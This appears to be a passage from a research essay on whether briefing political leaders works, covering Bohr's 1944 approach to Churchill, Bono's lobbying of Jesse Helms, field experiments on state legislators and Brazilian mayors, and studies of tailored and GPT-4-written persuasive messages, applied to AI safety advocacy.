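Churchill already knew that atomic weapons mattered. He had alluded to them in a magazine article in the 1920s and returned to nuclear energy in several others, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*. His aims appear most clearly in the agreement he later signed with Roosevelt, which kept the bomb secret and continued Anglo-American collaboration on it after the war. Bohr asked him to give up part of the secret while Britain still depended on the Americans for its share in the project, and did so in May 1944, only a few weeks before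 the invasion of France.

The meeting went badly. Churchill had his scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, with him. Graham Farmelo's website quotes Bohr as complaining afterwards that "He scolded us like two schoolboys". Bohr wrote to Churchill to try to repair the damage. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), dated 22 May, he spends most of its eleven paragraphs praising the project and comparing its physicists with alchemists. He first raises the control of the weapon in the ninth, suggesting that recent progress "might therefore perhaps influence the judgment of the statesmen". He never mentions the Soviet Union or asks Churchill to do anything specific. He also says he fears he gave Churchill the wrong impression of his conversation in Washington.

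Some of the blame may therefore belong to Bohr. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, remarked in The New York Review of Books that even wise men could easily fail to understand what Bohr was talking about. It probably also hurt Bohr's case that he was a foreign scientist bringing a message about Britain's greatest secret from an American judge who had no official part in the project.

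But a clearer speaker than Bohr would probably have failed too. Hymans (2023), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, finds that high-ranking British officials tried in 1944 to discuss the bomb's use and later control with Washington, and that Churchill rebuffed them. These officials knew how to write a memorandum for him, so they should have done better if Bohr's manner had been the main obstacle.

Roosevelt was much friendlier. In July Bohr wrote him a memorandum, which Frankfurter delivered, and on 26 August Bohr and Roosevelt talked for an hour and a half. Bohr's son Aage, who was there, remembered that the president seemed to find the idea appealing. According to johnw's *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, Roosevelt said that Churchill often took a hard position at first and softened later, and that Stalin might be enough of a realist to cooperate.

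About three weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short note dated 18 September. They rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb project, which the British called "Tube Alloys", so that it could be put under international control. The matter was to remain "of the utmost secrecy", and they might use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". The note also called for enquiries into Bohr and steps to ensure "no leakage of information particularly to the Russians" (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*).

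Roosevelt may have changed his mind, or he may simply have been agreeable to each man in turn, Bohr in August and Churchill in September. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* says that he kept no minutes of the Hyde Park talks, so his reasons are unknown. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, written on 25 September 1944, Vannevar Bush complains that the president had apparently negotiated with Churchill about the project at Quebec, just before Hyde Park, without his American advisers and with Cherwell as the only technical expert present. Bush thought Roosevelt had considered the matter "only part way through". The Hyde Park agreement was kept so secret that after Roosevelt's death American officials had no authenticated text. Henry Stimson, the war secretary, had to ask for a copy, which Churchill enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

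Churchill would almost certainly have refused international control even without the May meeting, but the meeting probably made him suspicious of Bohr, its best-known advocate. Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saw little danger that Bohr would give away the project's more secret parts, and he went on helping at Los Alamos until the war ended. But once the two leaders had ordered enquiries into him, he was a poor choice to try again.

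The London Review of Books' review of Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* argues that personal relations among a few people shaped wartime atomic policy. This isn't necessarily encouraging for someone who has secured one meeting with a leader. Cherwell, whom Churchill trusted, attended the September talks in Quebec, and Bohr did not.

### Bono and Jesse Helms

Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and was famous for saying that foreign aid went down "ratholes". He believed in very limited government, especially overseas. He had fought gay activists over AIDS funding and over his statements about who was to blame for the disease. He was also a devout Christian with a long-standing concern for children, and he and his wife had adopted a nine-year-old boy with cerebral palsy.

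Bono, the singer of the Irish band U2, went to see Helms in September 2000 on behalf of Jubilee 2000, a campaign to write off the debts of the poorest countries. The name comes from Leviticus, in which God tells the Israelites to forgive debts every fifty years. President Clinton had promised American money for the scheme, but Congress had to approve the request for $435 million. Bono chose whom to lobby by asking "Who can stop this from happening?". He made his case to Helms in biblical terms and talked about starving children in Africa.

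Bono said afterwards that Helms wept. Helms's chief of staff, Jimmy Broughton, who was also in the room, thought people had overplayed the crying, according to CBS News' *U2 Jesse?* Busby's *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry*, the fullest study of the campaign, acknowledges that the tears "may be apocryphal." Busby interviewed Mark Lagon, another Helms aide, who remembered the senator as a "bit choked up" but still insistent that debt relief must not support corruption. Lagon also said that Christian conservatives had reached Helms before Bono did.

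Helms supported debt relief, and in October Congress approved the $435 million. Lagon thought Helms's backing could sway up to 25 of the most conservative senators, who would assume that anything acceptable to him was safe for them. Helms did not have to give up his belief in small government. Busby argues that this kind of framing usually works by connecting a policy to values the listener already holds, without changing those values much. In Sabatier and Weible's terms, Helms's deep core beliefs included a duty to the poor as well as a distrust of government, and Bono appealed to that duty.

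Several people besides Helms could have blocked the money, and campaigners used other arguments with them. Larry Summers, the treasury secretary, accepted that writing off the debts was honest accounting, because poor countries were never going to repay them. John Kasich, who chaired the House Budget Committee, liked the idea of freeing money for schools and health care. Sonny Callahan, an Alabama Republican who controlled the relevant spending bill in the House, was never really persuaded. He told Busby that he had "incurred the wrath of the church community worldwide," and he gave way because churches in members' districts were complaining and he could see that supporters had the votes.

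In July, two months before Bono met Helms, the House had voted 216 to 211 to add $155 million for debt relief. Clinton was also threatening to veto the budget. Debt relief cost little, and no powerful industry opposed it. Bread for the World, a Christian group in the coalition, gave most of the credit to churches and individuals, according to Christianity Today's *Jubilee 2000 Grassroots Activism Delivers Debt Relief* (2000). Congress would probably have approved the money even if Bono and Helms had never met, though perhaps later or in a smaller amount if Helms had fought it.

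The same campaign had to drop its religious message in Japan, where few people would have responded to Leviticus and the government held a large share of the debts. Campaigners and other governments instead presented debt relief as a test of Japan's standing in the world. Busby's interviews with Japanese officials suggest that this worked, partly because the foreign ministry wanted to win an argument with the finance ministry. This is better evidence for tailoring than the tears, because Japan changed its policy after hearing the new message, having not been moved by the first. However, pressure from the other rich countries was also growing at the time.

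The claim that Bono changed Helms's position on AIDS needs more care. Fox News' *Helms Reversal on AIDS Funding Wins Praise* says that Helms co-wrote a law authorising $600 million for AIDS after their first meeting. The dates do not fit:

- 27 June 2000: Helms's committee approved a global AIDS bill, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute (2000). He had separated it from a larger aid package that was stuck in another committee.
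- 26 July: the Senate passed the bill, which Associated Press' *Senate OKs $600M for AIDS* credits to Helms and Bill Frist, a Tennessee Republican.
- 19 August: Clinton (2000) signed it, as he records in *Statement on Signing the Global AIDS and Tuberculosis Relief Act of 2000*.
- 20 or 21 September: Bono met Helms, according to a campaigner's diary, *Bono on Campaign Trail to Cancel Global Debts*.

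When the bill passed, Helms praised it for helping orphans, whom he called "the most innocent victims" of the epidemic, and for supporting religious charities (Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Helms Praises Frist AIDS Bill*). So he had found a way to support AIDS funding that fit his beliefs before he met Bono.

Helms went further in February 2002, when he told a Christian conference on AIDS that he was "so ashamed I've done so little". He credited recent conversations with Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, and with Bono, who had told him that 2,002 verses in the Bible instruct people to help others (Fisher-Thompson (2002), in *Senator Helms Pledges More Attention to HIV/AIDS In Africa*). A month later, in *We Cannot Turn Away*, Helms (2002) proposed spending $500 million to stop mothers passing the virus to their babies, if private donors matched it. In it he thanked Samaritan's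 Purse, the Christian charity that had organised the conference, and its leader Franklin Graham, but did not mention Bono. He admitted that the proposal might seem inconsistent with his views on limited government, and answered that "not all laws are of this earth".

The Senate adopted a Helms amendment worth $200 million, according to The New American's *AIDS Funding*. This was less than the proposal. KFF Health News' *Helms Says Recent Statements on AIDS Applied Only to Africa* (2002) reports that Helms's change of heart did not extend to AIDS programmes in the United States. Holly Burkhalter of Physicians for Human Rights objected that saving babies without treating their mothers would leave many of the babies orphaned.

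President George W. Bush's much larger AIDS programme, PEPFAR, came in 2003, after Helms had left the Senate. Mark Dybul, who helped to design it, told the Miller Center that the White House wanted only its own staff and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading AIDS scientist, involved in the planning. Cheaper drugs had made treatment more practical, and Christian conservatives had taken up the cause. Busby thinks the alliance between liberals and religious conservatives on debt relief helped prepare the way. Bono may deserve some credit for that alliance, but his conversation with Helms was a small part of it, and Bush could have launched PEPFAR without that conversation.

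### Why remembered successes mislead

Advocates who cite Sachs or Bono are choosing from a biased sample. Suppose 1,000 advocates each get one meeting with a leader, and the meetings have no effect. If 5% of the leaders would have acted anyway, 50 advocates will have a success story. If the meetings raise the figure to 6%, there will be 60 stories, but only 10 of those leaders will have acted because of the meeting. The people involved will not know which 10, and someone who reads only the success stories will credit the advocate in all 60.

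Forgotten meetings took place very close to the famous ones. Sachs had talked to Roosevelt about uranium before their famous meeting, but hardly anybody remembers that earlier conversation. On the trip when Bono met Helms, he also met Callahan, who went on resisting. Whole campaigns are forgotten in the same way. *Is There a Constituency for Global Poverty?* (Busby 2012) lists efforts on Darfur, trade and small arms that had committed supporters but achieved much less than Jubilee 2000.

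Bohr's failure is also famous, largely because the arms race he feared took place. Few historians would have studied a scientist who gave Churchill an equally unwelcome warning that turned out to be wrong.

Memoirs add a second distortion. A conversation with brandy or tears makes a better story than two years of committee work, and the person telling it usually took part in it. Sachs is the source for the Napoleon story, Bono for the weeping and Bohr's son for Roosevelt's enthusiasm. Such accounts could mislead without anyone lying, because a participant remembers his own meeting vividly and knows little about the leader's other meetings that month.

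Institutions can also have reasons to exaggerate a story. Wellerstein notes that the American government inserted Einstein's letter into many early copies of its official report on the bomb. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so his apparent support made the weapon easier to justify. Exaggerating his role also helped Einstein by increasing his influence after the war.

Even a leader's own explanation is weak evidence of what persuaded them. Helms thanked Annan and Bono in February 2002 and Samaritan's Purse in March. Both statements may have been sincere, but politicians choose whom to thank with an audience in mind.

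Documents from before a meeting are often the best check on its effect. The AIDS bill of July 2000 shows that Helms's position had shifted before Bono arrived. Churchill had already rejected initiatives from British officials, which suggests that his refusal was not just a reaction to Bohr. A fairer sample would cover every meeting in a leader's appointment diary, including those that neither side wrote about.

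## Field experiments on contact with legislators

In a field experiment, researchers choose at random which officials an advocate will contact, then compare those officials with the rest. Officials who would have acted anyway should be about equally common in both groups, so they can't make a useless meeting look effective. The method needs many people who face a similar choice, so it can't test an appeal to a single president such as Roosevelt. Most of the experiments involve American state legislators, of whom there are about 7,300.

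Some researchers measure engagement with a message, such as clicking a link or attending a webinar. Others measure public support, such as cosponsoring a bill or endorsing it on social media. Very few track votes or policies. A legislator may click a link out of curiosity or cosponsor a bill that never comes to a vote.

### Emails about AI to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested emails about AI policy on more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They ran the experiment in late 2021 with an AI think tank, and the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. Each office received one of six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two frames:

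- The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for comparison, a short description of the think tank.
- The frame stressed either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI.

One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the description of the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat these two results as a tie. Both increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain description, a 34% increase would mean 13 or 14 in every 100.

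The two frames did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff write that this was true whatever the legislator's party. Sending the China story to Republicans and the wrongful arrest to Democrats would apparently have gained an advocate nothing. García Martínez formed a similar impression of party in her British briefings. Individual legislators may still respond better to one frame than the other. If half of each party prefers one frame and half prefers the other, the averages will match, but an advocate who knew which one a legislator preferred could do better. The experiment assigned frames at random, so it tested whether one frame is better in general, not whether an advocate can pick the right one for a particular person.

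Offices engaged more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet legislated on AI. The researchers see a dilemma, because the legislatures that most need outside information are often the least able to read it.

A click doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and a staffer may have made it. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* covers roll-call votes on state AI bills, which show a different pattern, with Democrats and liberals more likely to support consumer protection rules. Republicans may therefore read about a wrongful arrest as readily as Democrats do and still vote against a bill to address the problem.

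Neither frame concerned extinction. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a position on AI to defend. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied how partisanship entered a field that had at first appeared bipartisan. Party might matter more if the same six emails went out today.

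### The same briefing from a staffer and an advocate

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) measured support instead of clicks. In 2015, Zelizer worked with a staffer for the Veterans Caucus in an unnamed Southern state legislature. The staffer offered one-to-one briefings to 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. For each member, Zelizer randomly picked four of sixteen veterans' bills, and the staffer discussed only those. One bill would have let students in military training keep a state scholarship longer, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. The staffer explained the problem, the cost and the change in the law. A printed report named the bill's sponsors, but the staffer did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of it.

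Every member agreed to a meeting. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018), the dissertation that gives the fuller account, reports that members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the staffer had discussed with them and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). Members made 41 cosponsorships after briefings, compared with about 25 expected at the 8.1% rate.

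Most of the gain came from members who already leaned towards the bill. Zelizer estimated each member's leaning from how often they had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills, a crude version of the record an advocate compiles before a meeting. Among members with an average leaning, a briefing roughly doubled the chance of cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%. Among those who rarely supported the sponsor, it made hardly any difference. Zelizer treats this pattern cautiously because he could not assign leanings at random. The pattern was also statistically significant only when he measured leanings in the same session as the briefings, and the briefings might have affected that measure.

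One of the sixteen bills contained a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it. Members who had heard about that bill from the staffer were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it than other members, 93% of whom voted for it. Zelizer picked out this bill afterwards and had only 76 votes to compare, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But the result suggests that members were listening to what the staffer said, since a visit that merely reminded them of veterans should have increased support for every bill.

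Zelizer and two colleagues then tested whether lobbyists could do what the staffer had done, first in the same legislature a year later and then in a Northern one. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists. The Southern experiment again used sixteen veterans' bills and also included the staffer, so it has two rows in the table. The last column gives estimates adjusted for differences between bills, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero is compatible with no effect.

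| Legislature and date | Who made contact | How | Measure of support | Without treatment | With treatment | Adjusted effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern, March 2016 (81 members) | A disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans | In person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Southern, March 2016 (81 members) | The caucus staffer | In person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
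| Northern, May 2016 (210 members) | A private college's lobbyist | Email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Northern, January 2017 (206 members) | The same lobbyist | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Northern, March 2018 (196 members) | The president of a college association | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, including the veteran, who knew the legislature well, met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him, and gave them the same information as the staffer. Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was effective when it came from the staffer but not when it came from the lobbyist.

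Their figures don't fully support this conclusion. The staffer's raw lead of more than ten points shrinks to four after adjustment, because the staffer happened to get two bills that were popular anyway. With a standard error of 3.1, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +10 points. The gap of about five points between the staffer and the veteran could also be due to chance. The staffer's success the year before makes a real effect more believable, but the evidence that lobbyists do worse with identical information is suggestive at best.

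In the 2016 and 2017 Northern experiments, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet in support of funding for student aid and college buildings, but sent only the treated ones a one-page research report on the programme. The experiments therefore measured the effect of adding the report to a request, not the effect of the request itself. They make it unlikely that the report raised support by more than two or three points. The 2018 experiment did compare an email with no email, but no legislator in either group tweeted. When none of 96 people does something, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so the standard error of zero in the table overstates the result's precision.

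### A meeting over dinner

*Social Lobbying* (2022), by Christian Grose and colleagues, reports a much larger effect. A lobbying firm randomly divided the members of California's legislature into three groups. It asked one group for a meeting in their offices and another for a meeting in a restaurant, and left the third alone. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staffer to post on social media in support of a state policy.

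*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own account in Good Authority, reports that support in the restaurant group was more than 25 percentage points higher than in either of the other groups. Office meetings did no better than no contact. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40, and 25 points amounts to around ten people. Camp and colleagues cite a smaller effect of 12 points from the same experiment. Counting everyone the firm invited in one figure and only those who came in the other would explain the difference only if about half of the invited legislators stayed away, and the researchers say that the share who accepted was quite high.

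The researchers suggest that people are more relaxed and less often interrupted away from the office, and that they take a dinner invitation as a sign that the request matters. Meeting at a restaurant was least effective with legislators whose views were far from the interest group's. One of the researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm, which gives her a commercial interest in the result.

An AI safety advocate could read this as support for Ségerie's preference for long relationships over single briefings. The support is loose, because the legislators had one meal with a lobbyist rather than receiving useful notes for months, and the lobbyist wanted a post about an item in the state budget.

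### Brazilian mayors and tax letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the only experiment in this section that tracked whether a briefing led to a policy. The researchers worked with a confederation of Brazilian municipalities that was holding a convention for mayors. They randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors due to attend and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment, and the mayors took away a printed summary.

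About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the group without invitations, 32% of municipalities were. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors didn't attend, the average increase across all those invited must have been closer to four points, which is the better figure for an organisation deciding whether to send invitations.

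In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials from 579 municipalities how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then offered them the result of a real trial. On average, officials would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see it. They moved their estimates towards the result, and moved further when the trial was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimate. The researchers measured these changes within minutes, so they can't say how many lasted. In the experiment with tax letters, however, they still found changed beliefs more than a year later, even among the mayors' tax officials.

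Together, the two experiments are the best evidence that telling leaders about research can change both what they believe and what they do. The researchers point out that the policy was easy to adopt, since reminder letters are cheap and simple, a third of municipalities already used them, and a mayor can order them without asking anyone. They also acknowledge that some mayors may have acted because the session reminded them about unpaid taxes or because someone had recommended a policy, regardless of what the research said.

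### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the official had to do | Cost or opposition | Who supplied the information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer, 2015 | Cosponsor a veterans' bill | Some bills cost the state money, but few had open opponents | A legislative staffer | More support |
| Camp and colleagues, South | Cosponsor a veterans' bill | Similar, though business groups opposed one bill | An advocate for veterans | No detectable change |
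| Camp and colleagues, North | Tweet in favour of college funding | Little effort | Representatives of colleges | No detectable change |
| *Social Lobbying* | Post in favour of a budget item | Little effort | A lobbying firm | More support, but only after social meetings |
| Hjort and colleagues | Send letters to taxpayers | Cheap and simple | The mayors' own confederation, with university researchers | More municipalities sent letters |

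Almost nobody in the Northern legislature tweeted, while the Southern staffer's briefings brought in cosponsors, even though cosponsoring a bill takes more commitment than tweeting. The level of commitment therefore does not explain these results by itself. Legislators may have seen the tweet as a favour to a college and the bill as something voters would notice.

The source of the information fits the results somewhat better. The Southern staffer and the Brazilian confederation worked for the officials they were informing, whereas the veteran and the colleges wanted a particular result. Camp and colleagues refer to models of cheap talk, which predict little effect when legislators think a lobbyist's aims are extreme. But the Californian firm also wanted a particular result and apparently got it over dinner, so a source doesn't have to be neutral. That result depends on about ten people,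 however, and another trial might not repeat it.

Contact was less effective with likely opponents in both experiments that measured prior opposition. Zelizer's briefings did little for members who rarely supported a bill's sponsor, and the Californian dinners were least effective with legislators far from the interest group's views. This is a problem for advocates who hope to win over opponents with a well-chosen argument, but neither experiment tested that directly, because everyone heard much the same case. A briefing designed for sceptics might have worked better on them.

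Timing may also matter. Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists arrived when the bills were largely finished. They think lobbying may have more influence earlier, when someone is choosing which problems to work on or writing a bill's provisions. A count of cosponsors would not measure that influence. In Washington, CAIP's edits to three draft bills were an example of this earlier influence.

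### Who gets the meeting

An argument can't persuade an official who never hears it. Kalla and Broockman, whose research on doorstep conversations Ségerie cites, tested whether campaign donors get more access to officials. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom lived in the district and had given money to campaigns. It told only a randomly chosen group of the offices that the visitors were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told.

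The visitors were ordinary donors who weren't famous and hadn't given enormous sums, and the researchers expect big donors to get access even more easily. The experiment measured only access, so it doesn't show that donors got what they wanted from the meetings. But it does suggest that counting meetings gives a campaign a biased measure, because an AI company whose executives give to candidates may reach the member, while a small safety group with the same argument reaches a junior aide. An advocate who reports a meeting with "a congressional office" should say whether it was with the member or an aide.

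### Helping allies

Some political scientists explain lobbying as help for allies rather than persuasion. In their theory, a lobbyist gives research, drafting and political advice to legislators who already share the lobbyist's goal. Those legislators have many goals and little time, so free help lets them do more about the one they share with the lobbyist. The help works like a subsidy, which lets people have more of something they already want. On this view, lobbying opponents is usually a waste of effort, and trying to change a legislator's preferences makes sense only in fairly unusual conditions.

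The theory explains why records of lobbying can look like evidence of persuasion. For example, a chamber of 100 members might be evenly split on a bill. If a lobbyist meets 40 supporters and 10 opponents and changes no votes, 80% of the members she met will vote for the bill, compared with 20% of those she did not meet. The difference comes entirely from her choice of whom to meet. Real lobbyists appear to choose in a similar way. Using campaign contributions as a stand-in for contact, researchers have found that conservative groups are more likely to lobby members of Congress from conservative districts.

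Several of the AI cases fit this account at least as well as they fit persuasion. Alex Sobel already supported ControlAI when it helped him draft the shutdown clause, and Bernie Sanders was already suspicious of technology companies. The British signatures are harder to classify, because many of the members had hardly thought about the subject. A briefing may have given them a new belief, or it may have supplied a name and a text to sign for a concern they already had.

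An advocate could test the two explanations against each other. If briefings persuade, members who were sceptical beforehand should become more supportive. If briefings instead help allies, sceptics should stay sceptical, while members who already agreed should introduce more bills, ask more questions and recruit more colleagues. Zelizer's results are closer to the second prediction, though his briefings probably also taught friendly members new things about the bills. Testing this on AI would require recording each member's views before the first meeting, which no AI campaign described so far has reported doing.

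Helping allies would still be worthwhile if lobbying did little else. An advocate who believed this would write amendments for a friendly backbencher instead of looking for the perfect argument for a hostile one. In his dissertation, Zelizer also finds that legislators take many of their positions from close colleagues, and that combining cues from colleagues with a briefing raises support by more than the sum of their separate effects. A well-equipped ally might therefore reach sceptical colleagues whom the advocate could not.

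### Messages from constituents

Legislators may respond more to voters than to advocates. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment in which phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. *Call Your Legislator* reports a field experiment in Michigan that measured actual votes. The researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents about a particular bill, and they describe the estimated effect on voting as substantial.

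Polls can have a similar effect. In 2008 researchers asked 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. This supports CeSIA's and ControlAI's use of polls, although both groups quote national figures and the New Mexico legislators received local ones.

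But a poll can only influence an official who looks at it. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, ran a field experiment on whether state legislators would respond to public opinion and concluded that most did not care about learning it. Timing may explain the difference from New Mexico, where the results arrived for a special session on the spending the survey covered, so legislators had an immediate use for them.

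For someone like Helen Marsh, who privately agrees but fears her voters, a local poll or a few dozen calls could therefore be more effective than another briefing. They would be less effective if her party's leadership were the real obstacle.

### Decisions about restricting AI development

None of these experiments tested a request to restrict AI development. The actions that advocates and staffers successfully prompted were small, familiar and mostly popular. Reminder letters, for example, face no well-funded opposition, and a mayor can easily stop sending them. A legislator who votes to halt the training of more powerful AI models would be opposing some of the country's richest companies, and could expect opponents to blame her for lost investment or for a Chinese lead in AI. The closest comparison is the badly drafted bill in Zelizer's study, which had powerful opponents. The briefings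 seem to have lost it votes.

The Brazilian officials also had the advantage of being able to learn from completed trials, and they gave more weight to the larger ones. Nobody can run a similar trial of superintelligence. Advocates can show officials experiments on present AI models, but an official who accepts the results still has to accept a forecast about much more capable systems.

Even a positive effect might be too small. Suppose a bill in the United States Senate is four votes short, and those votes must come from a group of 44 senators who have so far opposed it. If briefings raised support within that group by five percentage points, as the Southern staffer's did for veterans' bills, they would add about two votes. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that an effect on cosponsorship of popular bills would be as large for a potentially decisive vote on a disputed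 one. Two votes could still matter if events or public pressure had already won over two other senators. In a closely divided chamber, an advocate also needs to persuade only the few members whose votes are in doubt, rather than the average member.

An experiment on the decision itself would be unlikely to detect an effect of that size. Suppose researchers briefed 50 randomly chosen senators, and half of the other 50 voted for a restriction. The briefings would have to raise support by about 28 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In the House of Representatives, with 435 members, the figure would be about 13 points. Zelizer could detect an effect of five points with only 76 legislators because he had sixteen bills, which gave him 1,216 pairs of a legislator and a bill to compare. A ban on superintelligence might come to a vote only once, and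 if the decision belonged to one governor or president, researchers would have no comparison group.

Winning individual members' votes also does not always change policy. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, observe that many researchers study how lobbying affects legislators but few study its effect on what finally happens to bills. Only six of the sixteen bills in Zelizer's study reached the house floor, and most of the others failed because of their cost, not for lack of support among members.

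State legislatures are large enough for more informative experiments on AI. An advocacy group that cannot brief every office at once could randomly choose which to brief first, record each office's views beforehand, and compare the early offices with the late ones over a whole session. It could also randomise the argument, giving half of the offices a standard briefing and half a briefing tailored to the legislator's record. Counting questions asked, amendments drafted and bills cosponsored as well as votes would improve its chance of detecting a modest effect. Such experiments may be rare partly because a group could learn that its briefings do nothing, which would be useful to its donors but perhaps not to the group.

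## Experiments comparing tailored with general messages

Most of the field experiments on legislators tested whether contacting them works, not how much tailoring the message to one person adds. Researchers have studied the effect of tailoring mainly with members of the public, usually online and on subjects such as immigration or climate policy.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on which message the tailored one is compared with. If conservatives prefer a patriotic argument for a policy to an argument about equality, an advocate learns not to send them the equality argument. But to decide whether tailoring is worth the work, she needs to compare the tailored message with the best single message she could give everybody.

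### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means defending a policy with moral values that the listener holds, even if the speaker supports it for other reasons. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) gave American conservatives arguments for same-sex marriage and national health insurance, and American liberals arguments for high military spending and for making English the official language. Some participants read arguments based on their own side's values, and others read arguments based on the opposing side's. For example, an argument for military spending based on liberal values might present the armed forces as a route to social equality.

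Conservatives found the case for same-sex marriage more persuasive when it appealed to patriotism than when it rested on fairness and equality. Stanford News (2015) reports that on all four issues, messages were more persuasive when they fitted the audience's values. Feinberg and Willer (2019) reviewed the research and judged moral framing an effective tool, especially in politics. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* tests whether such arguments could weaken liberals' and conservatives' attachment to their own party's candidate in the 2016 presidential election. In two other experiments, candidates who favoured economic redistribution attracted broader support when they framed their platforms around values such as patriotism. Most of the published results are favourable, though a few studies have raised doubts.

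Feinberg and Willer also suggest that advocates seldom argue this way because people tend to make a moral case using the values that convinced them. Strong convictions make it harder to argue from anyone else's values. Geoffrey Miller is a national conservative, so he had less of this difficulty when addressing other national conservatives.

The original experiments mostly show that an argument matched to its audience is more persuasive than one written for the other side. Feinberg and Willer did not test anything like ControlAI's British briefing, which was written for neither side.

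### Advertisements chosen for each viewer

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used the harder comparison. Microtargeting means using personal data to decide which political message each person sees. They studied two policies, a universal basic income and the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021. They first showed more than 23,000 people either basic facts about a policy or one of many video advertisements for it. They then used the results to train a statistical model to predict which advertisement would work best on which sort of person.

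They then assigned over 5,000 new participants to one of four groups. One group saw only the basic facts, another saw the advertisement that had done best overall, a third saw an advertisement picked at random, and the fourth saw whichever advertisement the model predicted would suit them.

Choosing which advertisement to show each person by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. If the best advertisement raised support by three percentage points, advertisements chosen this way would raise it by about five. The gain was mainly on one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Choosing by up to four characteristics did no better than choosing by one.

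The last result is the most useful for an advocate because it suggests that most of the benefit may come from one well-chosen fact about a person, and that a longer profile may add little. But the researchers knew which fact to use only because they had already tested the advertisements on thousands of people.

### Messages written by a language model

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had no such test data. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 model to write a message of about 200 words for each person on the spot. Some of the 8,587 participants read a message tailored to facts they had given about themselves, such as age and party. Others read one tailored to the wrong facts, or the best message GPT-4 could write without knowing anything about the reader. The table gives the change in support, in percentage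 points, compared with people who read no persuasive message.

| Issue | Correctly tailored | Best general message | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

In the NATO row, the general message did better than both the correctly and the wrongly tailored messages. Correct tailoring was nearly six times as effective as wrong tailoring, so an experiment with only those two groups would have made tailoring look very effective. The general message also clearly beat the tailored message on China. On renewable energy, most people already agreed, and no message moved them much.

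On average, the gap between the tailored and general messages could be due to chance. The plausible effect of tailoring, calculated from the published averages and p-value, ranges from a gain of about one point to a loss of more than three. Messages tailored with nine facts about a person did no better than those tailored with one. Tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or older than on younger people, but Hackenburg and Margetts checked several subgroups, and one such difference can easily arise by chance.

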